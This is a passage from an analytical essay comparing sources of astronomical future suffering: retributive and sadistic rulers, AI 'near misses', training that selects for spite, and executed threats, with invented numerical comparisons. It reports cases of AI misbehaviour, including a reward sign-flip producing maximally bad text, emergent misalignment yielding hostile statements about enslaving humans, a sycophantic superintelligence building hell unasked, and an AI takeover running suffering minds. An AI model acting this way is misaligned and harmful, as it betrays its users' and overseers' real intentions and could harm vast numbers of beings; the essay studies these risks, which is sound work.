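The danger of lasting suffering comes mainly from retributivism, the belief that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer. A fanatic who only wants to exterminate his enemies will eventually run out of victims. Most people seem to hold retributivist views to some extent, whereas few want suffering for its own sake. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* counts a wish for deserved suffering as a form of sadism too, even if the person takes no pleasure in it.

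Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who passed their quality checks. They asked whether people should create hell, if it doesn't exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They counted respondents as consistent only if they agreed, separately chose "forever" as the right length of punishment for the worst people, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. Between 11% and 14% of respondents met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

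These figures are alarming, but people often answer abstract questions carelessly. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with creating hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and fewer than 11% met all three conditions. Only 13% of the original Pakistani sample passed the quality checks. Some respondents may simply have been expressing disapproval of evil. People may also be milder when they face an actual wrongdoer. In an economic experiment with nearly 2,000 participants, people who would otherwise have punished harshly were willing to punish less if they could tell the offender why.

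Support for creating hell had a weak correlation of 0.25 with a measure of sadism. One accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so most people who want eternal punishment are probably not unusually sadistic.

Retributive wishes will probably last longer than sadistic ones. Someone who demands justice can say so openly and attract followers, whereas a sadist usually has to hide his motives. A doctrine of punishment can also pass from one generation of rulers to the next, but a ruler's taste for cruelty may disappear when he is replaced. According to Althaus and his co-authors, fanatics are more likely to approve of their own values on reflection than people with dark traits, many of whom wish they didn't have those traits. An AI system that acted on what a fanatic wanted after reflection might therefore still carry out the punishment.

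Religious belief could raise or lower the risk of such suffering. Christianity and Islam both teach that hell exists, but also that judgment belongs to God. The authors know of no serious theologian who has proposed that humans should build a hell themselves, but they worry about believers who misread their religion or want to make scripture come true.

Retribution also has a limit that sadism lacks, because it requires someone to be guilty. A regime that punished 1% of the eight billion people alive today would have 80 million victims, far fewer than the number of animals on farms, though each victim might suffer much more. The total suffering would become astronomical only if the punishment lasted extremely long or the regime kept finding new people to punish. It could keep finding them if its members competed to prove their loyalty by denouncing others, as in the French Terror and China's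 Cultural Revolution.

### Near misses

An AI system could also pursue suffering because of a mistake in its goals. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports a harmless version of this at OpenAI. Researchers were training a small language model to write text that people rated highly, but a change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people rated lowest. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

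The model's text was still fluent, and it was as bad as possible by the raters' standards. A system that had learned nothing about human preferences could not have done this. A much more powerful system would also have to have learned what people value to produce the opposite. Progress in teaching AI systems human values could therefore make near misses more likely at first, by replacing systems that ignore suffering with ones that get human values almost right.

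Few people have estimated the probability of a catastrophic reversal. Kokotajlo informally put it at about 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten. An exact repeat of the 2019 bug seems unlikely in a leading model today. Developers test models throughout training. They also combine many tasks and sources of feedback, so a single reversed sign would probably not reverse everything the model had learned. A model that behaved as badly as possible would also be easy to notice, unless it were capable enough to hide its behavior.

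Less literal errors are harder to rule out. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI systems should enslave humans. A narrow fault in training had affected its behaviour much more widely. These were only written answers, and they don't show that the model had a lasting desire to harm anyone.

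A system could also cause a catastrophe while giving its user what he wanted. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a hypothetical superintelligence that is extremely sycophantic and serves a religious fanatic. It creates heaven and hell without being told to, because he expects both to exist. This could count as retribution if the user would have approved, or as a near miss if he would not.

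### How training could select for spite

A system might acquire a desire to harm others even if its reward contains no mistake. An agent is spiteful if, at least in some situations, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. Spite differs from wanting others to suffer. If Red were spiteful, destroying Blue's favourite works of art would satisfy it even if no one felt pain. But if Blue cared most about preventing suffering, Red would want to cause suffering.

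Spite can be profitable when others can see it. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units they make. If both care only about profit, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Suppose instead that one of them visibly dislikes its rival's profit as much as it likes its own. Its best choice is to make 6 units, however many the rival makes. The rival's best response is to make 3, so the spiteful firm earns 18 and the rival 9. But if both firms are equally spiteful, both make 6 units, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

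If developers kept copying whichever AI agents earned the most in this market, they would unintentionally select for some spite. The process would settle when each agent disliked its rival's profit a third as much as it liked its own. Each firm would then make 4.5 units and earn 13.5, less than it would earn if both were selfish.

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022) examined this kind of selection in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. They point out that an agent can get the same benefit without being spiteful. In the example, it could always make 6 units. If complicated strategies are at a disadvantage, selection in a single game will favour a simple rule like this. But an agent that plays many games would need a separate rule for each, and with enough games, a general preference about how others fare is simpler than all those rules.

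Developers train AI systems on a wide variety of tasks, so general preferences could well emerge, but they need not be spiteful. If two firms compete by setting prices rather than quantities for similar but not identical products, a firm that visibly cares about its rival's profit could gain by charging more, because the rival would then raise its price too. Training would select for spite only if it included many situations in which looking hostile makes others back down. Most training today rewards models for completing tasks and giving answers that people approve of.

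A direct test of whether a model prefers to harm others would let it give up some of its own payoff to reduce another's, with no later advantage. In 2024 Mia Taylor proposed a research agenda for measuring how AI systems might develop preferences that lead to conflict, but the agenda is a plan for such tests and reports no results. Payne's simulated nuclear crises don't show whether models have a preference for harm either, because a model may escalate to win a dispute without one.

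### How these sources differ from threats

| Source | Does the agent want the suffering? | Would a concession stop it? | Is one dominant agent enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed threat | Not necessarily | Yes, if it comes in time | No, someone must have something to concede |
| Sadism | Yes | Usually not, though payment might | Yes |
| Retribution | Yes, for the guilty | Only if submission counts as repentance | Yes |
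| Near miss | The system may, but its designers don't | No | Yes |
| Spite | Only if it frustrates others | Not reliably | Only if others remain to be harmed |

An agent that wants suffering has no reason to limit it, so R, the share of resources used for harm, could be much larger than for a threat. If a threatener uses 2% of a star system's resources to execute a threat and a sadist uses all of them in the same way, the sadist causes 50 times as much suffering. But few sadists would want to use everything to cause suffering, and one who also wants luxury or admiration might agree to stop in return for more of them. Althaus and his co-authors expect malevolent individuals to accept such deals more readily than fanatics, who often regard compromise as betrayal.

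A single dominant power would almost eliminate executed threats, but it wouldn't increase the expected suffering from cruelty unless cruel people are better at achieving dominance or neighbouring powers would have restrained them. Suppose every power has a 1% chance of having a cruel ruler. If one power controls the whole universe, there is a 1% chance that its ruler is cruel. If 100 equal powers share the universe, there is a 63% chance that at least one has a cruel ruler, assuming the chances are independent. In both cases, cruel rulers control 1% of resources on average.

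In January 2026, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave a 74% chance that transformative AI would leave several powers in competition, up from 67% the previous August. If that division lasted, the possibility of a single dominant power would reduce the expected suffering from threats by only about a quarter. But the forecast is about the arrival of transformative AI, and one power might still defeat the others later.

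### Suffering with two causes

Cruel and fanatical agents may also make and execute threats. Althaus and Baumann cite a study in which Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy all correlated with the use of harsh tactics at work, including threats of punishment. This is weak evidence about executed threats, because the correlations don't show how often people carried out their threats. But an agent that enjoys the threatened harm, or considers it just, loses less by carrying out the threat and may even gain.

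Fanatics might also get fewer concessions, even though their threats are more believable. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that people trust a fanatic's threats more than his promises. Suppose Blue would lose 10 by conceding and 100 if Red created the suffering. If Red is an ordinary threatener who has a 50% chance of following through and would leave Blue alone after a concession, Blue does better to concede, because it loses 10 instead of an average of 50. A fanatical Red might have a 90% chance of tormenting the minds if Blue refuses and an 85% chance even if Blue concedes. Blue would then lose 90 on average by refusing and 95 by conceding, so it refuses.

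When a vengeful power executes a threat, the suffering can have two causes. Suppose 1,000 powers each have an opportunity to threaten another:

- 900 are ordinary. One in five makes a threat and executes it 5% of the time, which leads to 9 executed threats.
- 100 are vengeful. Half of them make a threat and execute it 40% of the time, which leads to 20 executed threats.

Each executed threat causes one unit of suffering. The vengeful powers cause another 5 units through cruelty unrelated to threats, so the total is 34.

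If we classify suffering by the event that led to it, threats account for 29 units and cruelty for 5. But if the 100 vengeful powers were ordinary, they would execute one threat instead of 20 and cause no other cruelty, and the total would fall from 34 units to 10. By this comparison, we could attribute 24 units to vengefulness and only 10 to threats.

| How we assign the suffering | Threats | Cruelty and vengeance |
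|---|---|---|
| By the event that led to it | 29 | 5 |
| By what ordinary powers would have done | 10 | 24 |
| Shared suffering divided equally | 19.5 | 14.5 |

The ranking changes because 19 of the units required both a vengeful power and a refused threat. This comparison defines threat-driven suffering without regard to the threatener's feelings, which gives the first row. Someone who attributes everything that malevolent or fanatical agents do to their values will get something closer to the second. Both approaches are reasonable, but taking the larger figure for each source would count those 19 units twice, giving a total of 53 instead of 34.

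The choice of method matters much less if vengeful powers are rare. If there were 10 of them instead of 100, with 990 ordinary powers, threats would account for more suffering than cruelty under both methods: about 12 units compared with 0.5 under the first, and 10 compared with 2.4 under the second.

Estimating how much suffering each measure would remove is more useful for deciding what to prevent. In the original example, keeping vengeful agents out of power would remove 24 units. Surrogate goals would remove only 9 if every ordinary threatener accepted the harmless substitute and every vengeful one insisted on real suffering.

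## Published estimates and a numerical comparison

Nobody seems to have published a probability for astronomical suffering caused by executed threats. There are a few rough rankings and even fewer numerical estimates, and most of them are about s-risks in general or something else.

### Claims about threats and conflict

The Effective Altruism Foundation, which ran the research group now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, made the boldest claim. In its plan for 2020, it wrote that strategic threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI agents or by people with AI assistance, "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". The ranking is by expected suffering, so it doesn't imply that such threats are likely. It is also cautious, since threats could rank third and still be among the largest sources.

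When a reader asked which scenarios this referred to, the respondent said that they mostly involve artificial minds, but that the foundation also gave some weight to sources of suffering nobody had thought of. The respondent found it hard to think about future technology and agents in enough detail, so the foundation preferred general measures, such as research on peaceful bargaining and making it less likely that several rival powers share control of the future. This suggests that the ordering came from a general judgment about conflict, without separate estimates of M, X, R and S.

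Max Daniel gave a different ordering in a 2017 talk, published as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks*. He thought evil intent accounted for only a tiny part of what we should worry about, and that accident and conflict were more plausible routes to astronomical suffering. He illustrated this with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. Greta, a human mind running on a computer, refuses to manage her owner's smart home. Matt, whose job is to make her comply, has no interest in her suffering, but he speeds up her experience of time so that she spends months in solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

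Daniel didn't say whether accident or conflict would cause more suffering, and conflict includes ordinary war as well as threats. He also didn't discuss dictators who use AI to stay in power forever, a possibility Althaus and Baumann considered three years later. His low estimate of evil intent is therefore weaker evidence against malevolent rulers as a major source of suffering than it first appears.

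Baumann considers it an open question how expected suffering is distributed among the kinds of s-risk. This is compatible with the foundation's claim, but it is a reason not to read "among the largest" as "the largest".

The clearest optimistic statement about threats is in a footnote to Brauner and Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They accept that blackmail could lead agents to create minds designed to suffer, especially if altruistic and indifferent agents share the future. But they expect these scenarios to involve few resources, because uncooperative acts are bad for everyone. They add that the two groups could also gain by trading.

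This is a claim about R, the share of resources used, and partly about how often threats are carried out, but it doesn't settle how much suffering there would be. According to the same article, minds designed for extreme experiences might be orders of magnitude more efficient at producing them than minds designed for work. The brain uses only about 20% of the human body's energy, only part of that supports conscious experience, and only part of that supports the most intense experiences. If each of those last two fractions were a tenth, a mind designed for intensity could be up to 500 times as efficient, so even a small R could allow a lot of suffering.

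Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that future agents are unlikely to want the exact opposite of what we would want after careful reflection, because most possible goals have nothing to do with ours. This is a good reason to expect few sadistic agents, but agents can make threats without being sadistic.

They also argue that a civilisation able to avoid extinction and settle space must be good at coordination. This skill would reduce executed threats if the civilisation avoided extinction by making fair agreements. But it might have avoided extinction through mutual deterrence, in which case its members would be practised at making threats.

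### Estimates for s-risks as a whole

Daniel argued that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than human extinction caused by AI, because both could result from the same technology. The comparison covers every kind of s-risk. His main examples of accidents are artificial minds that suffer but can't tell anyone, and an AI system that runs suffering minds because they are useful for its arbitrary goal.

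The second example requires an AI takeover, digital minds that can suffer, and a system that would use such minds on a large scale. In February 2026, a group of 59 leaders and researchers concerned with existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. If we assume that an AI takeover has this probability, and invent a figure of 50% for each of the other two conditions, the probability of by-product suffering from this route is about 6%. Readers may disagree about whether that is "not much" less than 25%.

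DiGiovanni calls the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction. He and Daniel could both be right, because this comparison covers only the worst cases. DiGiovanni mentions two general reasons to expect s-risks to be improbable: there is no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future for purposes other than suffering. The second reason counts more against suffering caused by cruelty than against suffering from by-products or threats, since agents pursuing other purposes can still cause those.

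A LessWrong user asked whether researchers had an informed view of how likely s-risks are compared with extinction. The main answer was that there was no consensus, although many people considered s-risks very unlikely compared with either extinction or successful alignment. It included no numerical estimate. The respondent was particularly worried about a sadistic human controlling an obedient superintelligence, which would put malevolence ahead of threats.

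Lukas Gloor, a suffering-focused researcher, estimated in an essay he last updated in 2021 that, if civilisation settles space, a nearly perfect future is about 40 times less likely than one with much less happiness. The second group includes futures that are mostly happy, so the estimate doesn't mean that terrible futures are 40 times likelier than good ones. Gloor thought that futures containing almost nothing but suffering were also very rare.

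| Who | Claim | Number or ordering | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Foundation | May be among the largest sources of expected suffering | Ordering | Strategic threats |
| Brauner and Grosse-Holz | Seems to involve few resources | Rough size | Blackmail |
| Daniel | Not much less likely than extinction from AI | Ordering | All s-risks |
| DiGiovanni | Much less likely than extinction | Ordering | The worst s-risks |
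| Gloor | 40 times less likely than much less happy futures | Number | Nearly perfect futures |
| Kokotajlo | About 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten | Number | An AI system with reversed goals |

Neither number is about threats. Most of the suffering-focused researchers quoted here have worked for the Center on Long-Term Risk or its predecessors, so where they agree, they shouldn't count as several independent experts.

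The Center on Long-Term Risk describes its focus as conflict scenarios and cooperation, and its current work gives some indication of what its researchers worry about. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its empirical researchers study how language models acquire malicious personas and whether training on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss makes models spiteful. Its conceptual researchers are drafting proposals to persuade AI companies to use safe Pareto improvements, the family of bargaining methods that includes surrogate goals.

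The Center is working on both malevolence and conflict, but we can't infer from this which it considers the larger source of suffering. An organisation might work on the smaller source because fewer people study it or because it is easier to reduce. The Center's work on safe Pareto improvements implies that it thinks AI systems might not adopt these methods for making threats less harmful without encouragement, since the work would otherwise be mostly unnecessary. The Center has also studied why they might not.

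### A worked illustration

The values below are invented to show how the comparison works and are not a forecast. For each source, the calculation multiplies three inputs:

*expected suffering = probability × share of resources × intensity*

The probability for executed threats combines C, M and X from the earlier decomposition. The intensity of by-product suffering is set to 1. A result of 1 would mean that all available resources were certain to go into activities with the usual amount of by-product suffering.

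| Source | Probability | Share of resources | Intensity | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malevolent rule | 1% | 10% | 10 | 0.01 |
| Executed threats | 5% | 0.1% | 100 | 0.005 |
| By-products | 30% | 1% | 1 | 0.003 |

Expected suffering is highest for malevolent rule, the least likely source here, and lowest for by-products, the most likely. If the assumed intensity for threats is 10 instead of 100, their expected suffering falls to 0.0005 and they rank last. If it is 1,000, their expected suffering rises to 0.05 and they rank first.

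The other inputs can change the order too. The next table gives the value of each input at which the order changes if everything else stays the same.

| Change in the ranking | Probability | Share of resources | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats rise to first | above 10% | above 0.2% | above 200 |
| Threats fall to last | below 3% | below 0.06% | below 60 |
| By-products overtake threats | above 50% | above 1.7% | above 1.7 |
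| By-products rise to first | impossible | above 3.3% | above 3.3 |
| Malevolent rule falls to second | below 0.5% | below 5% | below 5 |
| Malevolent rule falls to last | below 0.3% | below 3% | below 3 |

A higher probability alone can't make by-products the largest source, because even at 100% their expected suffering would only equal that of malevolent rule. Someone who ranks them first must also believe that, compared with the assumptions here, by-products use more resources, by-products involve worse suffering, or the other sources are smaller.

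Small changes in several inputs can move threats from first to last in the ranking. Threats rank first, just ahead of malevolent rule, with a probability of 6%, a share of 0.13% and an intensity of 130, but last with 4.2%, 0.084% and 84. There are no good grounds for preferring one of these sets of guesses to the other.

The invented values from the start of the comparison give yet another ranking. Threats come to 0.3% × 2% × 1,000 = 0.06, and by-products to 30% × 10% × 1 = 0.03. If malevolent rule stays at 0.01, it moves from first to last.

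### Inputs that should change together

The tables change one input at a time, but some inputs should change together. Raising the intensity for threats to 1,000 while leaving it at 10 for malevolent rule assumes that a threatener causes suffering a hundred times more efficiently than a sadist. This might be true if the sadist prefers methods that amuse him, while the threatener looks for whatever its target finds most unbearable. But if the intensity is high because advanced technology can produce extreme suffering with few resources, the sadist could use the same technology. Multiplying both intensities by ten gives 0.1 for malevolent rule and 0.05 for threats, so malevolent rule still ranks higher.

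Intensity and share can also offset each other, because a threatener needs only enough harm to make its target concede. If intensity rises to 1,000, share may fall to 0.01%, which leaves expected suffering at 0.005. Intensity changes the ranking only if threateners don't adjust the size of their threats this way.

If each probability above is conditional on digital minds being able to suffer, a 50% chance that they can't would halve all three results without changing their order.

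Gloor points out another connection. An AI system with altruistic goals could prevent much by-product suffering but also give unaligned systems a target for extortion. Suppose there is a 50% chance that powerful altruistic systems exist. The probability of by-product suffering might be 10% if they do and 50% if they don't, and the probability of executed threats 10% and close to 0%. The averages are 30% and 5%, as in the illustration. But if altruistic systems certainly exist, threats account for 0.01 and by-products for 0.001. If they certainly don't, by-products account for 0.005 and threats for almost nothing.

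Uncertainty about an input can also increase its average. Suppose someone thinks the intensity for threats is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000. The average is 505, about five times the geometric mean of 100, which they might have used instead. With an intensity of 505, threats come first at about 0.025. A person could therefore consider it only 50% likely that threats are the largest source and still give them the highest expected suffering.

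This favors whichever source people understand least. That is justified if the high value really is that plausible, but people can also produce a high average by adding an extreme possibility they have no evidence for. The same adjustment applies to the other sources. If the intensity for malevolent rule is equally likely to be 1 or 100, its average is about 50, and malevolent rule comes first again with 0.05.

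### Which inputs people disagree about

The 5% probability for executed threats is much higher than the 0.3% that the earlier invented values for C, M and X gave. Using 0.3% and leaving everything else unchanged would put threats last, at 0.0003. One way to reach 5% is to set C to 74%, the probability Metaculus forecasters gave to several powers competing after transformative AI, and X to 46%, the execution rate from sanctions. M would then have to be about 15%. So 5% is plausible if future powers behave somewhat like governments, but too high if refusal policies or better bargaining work as their advocates hope.

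The next table pairs each position from earlier in the comparison with the inputs it depends on. The values are again invented, and each row changes only the inputs it lists.

| Position | Input it changes | New value | Largest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates of refusing every threat | Probability of executed threats | 0.7% | Malevolent rule |
| Optimists about surrogate goals | Average intensity of threats | 10 | Malevolent rule |
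| Brauner and Grosse-Holz | Share for threats; probability of malevolent rule | 0.01%; 0.1% | By-products |
| Daniel on evil intent | Probability of malevolent rule | 0.1% | Threats |
| Althaus and his co-authors on fanaticism | Probability of malevolent or fanatical rule | 3% | Malevolent or fanatical rule |
| Tomasik on suffering subroutines | Share for by-products | 10% | By-products |
| Vinding on intense suffering in competitive futures | Intensity of by-products | 10 | By-products |
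| Moorhouse and MacAskill on moral trade | Share for by-products | 0.1% | Malevolent rule |

The value in the first row is based on the assumptions that 1% of potential threateners ignore refusal policies and that there is a 74% chance that several powers coexist. The value in the second row is based on the assumption that 90% of executed threats strike a harmless substitute.

The Effective Altruism Foundation's view that threats are among the largest sources of astronomical suffering doesn't need its own row, because threats already rank second in the illustration. This view would be wrong if any of the first three rows were right. Advocates of surrogate goals can agree with it, since many of them work on surrogate goals because they expect threats to cause a lot of suffering without such goals.

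Daniel's row may be surprising, because an argument that seems optimistic about human nature can strengthen the relative case for worrying about threats. If malevolent rulers are very unlikely, threats and by-products both matter more by comparison. Daniel wasn't arguing that threats are the largest source of astronomical suffering.

Two changes to the calculation can't fully represent Brauner and Grosse-Holz's views. They also think that a little concern for digital workers could prevent most of the workers' suffering, which would reduce by-product suffering as well. Their main conclusion is that reducing the risk of human extinction is good in expectation, partly because space settlement seems good on most views that value welfare. They expect agents to devote many more resources to creating happiness than to creating suffering, although they call the value of space settlement very uncertain.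 Someone could accept all this and still think that threats cause most of the suffering that remains. Shulman's argument about the energy needed for pain and pleasure also leaves the ranking unchanged, because the calculation doesn't include happiness.

Some of these disagreements are easier to investigate than others. Researchers can test, at least in simple settings, whether AI agents refuse threats or respond properly to surrogate goals. They can also study whether training makes agents spiteful. Evidence about what share of a star system a future civilisation would use to carry out a threat is much harder to get. Research on the easier questions could move threats to last place in the ranking even if nobody learns more about that share.

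### Whether these products mean anything

A sceptic could object that multiplying three guesses produces a worse guess. If someone overestimates each input by a factor of three, the product is 27 times too high. The largest result in the illustration is about three times the smallest, so errors much smaller than those could reverse the order.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, says that there is little empirical evidence for estimating the probabilities of AI catastrophes in general, so experts often give their best guesses. Lohn accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available, but argues that policymakers don't have to ask for it as probabilities, and recommends other ways of handling uncertainty.

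The comparison also depends on how many steps each estimate is divided into. Executed threats have separate factors for the coexistence of rival powers, a threat and its execution, while by-products have a single probability of 30%. But suffering as a by-product also requires several steps: that digital minds can suffer, indifferent agents hold power, their best methods involve suffering, and nobody finds and adopts a substitute. If each step had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the probability would be about 6%, not 30%. Threats may therefore seem improbable partly because people have examined them in more detail.

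Engineers also break accidents in dangerous industries into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps, but they often have records of how frequently valves fail or operators make mistakes. Here, the only recorded frequencies come from governments, firms and experimental subjects, and they don't measure the events being estimated.

The reply is that anyone who ranks the sources already relies on such products. Someone who says that by-products matter more than threats because they are more likely assumes that threats aren't bad enough to make up for being rarer, and the opposite ranking, based on severity, assumes that threats aren't too rare. Leaving out the numbers hides these assumptions and makes them harder to challenge.

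Replacing amounts with a simple scale doesn't avoid the problem. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart of expert ratings of AI risks, scores harm from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic and averages the scores by probability. A risk with a 95% chance of negligible harm and a 5% chance of catastrophe would score 1.2, while a risk that was certain to cause minor harm would score 2. This scale suits comparisons of harm over a few years, but it treats a catastrophe as only five times as bad as negligible harm. A catastrophe that killed a million people and one that filled a galaxy with suffering would both score 5. An improbable source could therefore hardly ever rank first, however much suffering it caused.

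The calculation is more convincing if we ask how high the intensity for threats would have to be for them to rank first, rather than whether it is 100. In the illustration, it would have to be 200 if the probability is 5%, or about 3,300 if the probability is 0.3%. Readers can then judge whether the intensity is that high without pretending to know its exact value.

We could also leave the sources unranked. Suppose threats have a probability between 0.5% and 10%, a share between 0.01% and 1%, and an intensity between 10 and 1,000. Their expected suffering then ranges from 0.000005 to 1. If by-products have a probability between 10% and 60% and a share between 0.1% and 10%, their expected suffering ranges from 0.0001 to 0.06. The range for threats includes the range for by-products, so these assumptions don't support either order. Leaving the sources unranked may be the most honest result,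 but a person with limited time or money still has to choose what to work on. They could choose something that helps under several rankings, such as keeping vengeful agents out of power, which would reduce both cruelty and executed threats.

Some people would prefer to ignore very small probabilities. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* discusses this as a response to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an infinite reward tomorrow in exchange for $100 today. Multiplying even a tiny chance that the stranger is honest by an infinite reward seems to justify paying, which many people find absurd. They could avoid this conclusion by treating probabilities below some threshold as zero, but any threshold seems arbitrary.

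The Center argues that s-risks as a whole are too likely to ignore in this way. It points to the many separate routes to them, causes familiar from history, and technology and population growth that could increase their scale. It also says that nobody can calculate their precise probability. Its argument about separate routes is weaker if those routes depend on the same condition. The earlier figure of 18% for ten scenarios with a 2% chance each is based on the assumption that they are independent. If all ten require a condition with a 4% chance of being met, such as lasting space settlement, their combined chance can't exceed 4%.

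Even if the Center is right about s-risks as a whole, a probability threshold could still exclude executed threats. Someone who ignored everything below 1% would include them at a probability of 5% but not at 0.3%. The result also depends on how finely one divides the sources. If executed threats consist of ten mutually exclusive scenarios with a probability of 0.5% each, the same person would include them as a group, at 5%, but ignore each scenario considered separately.
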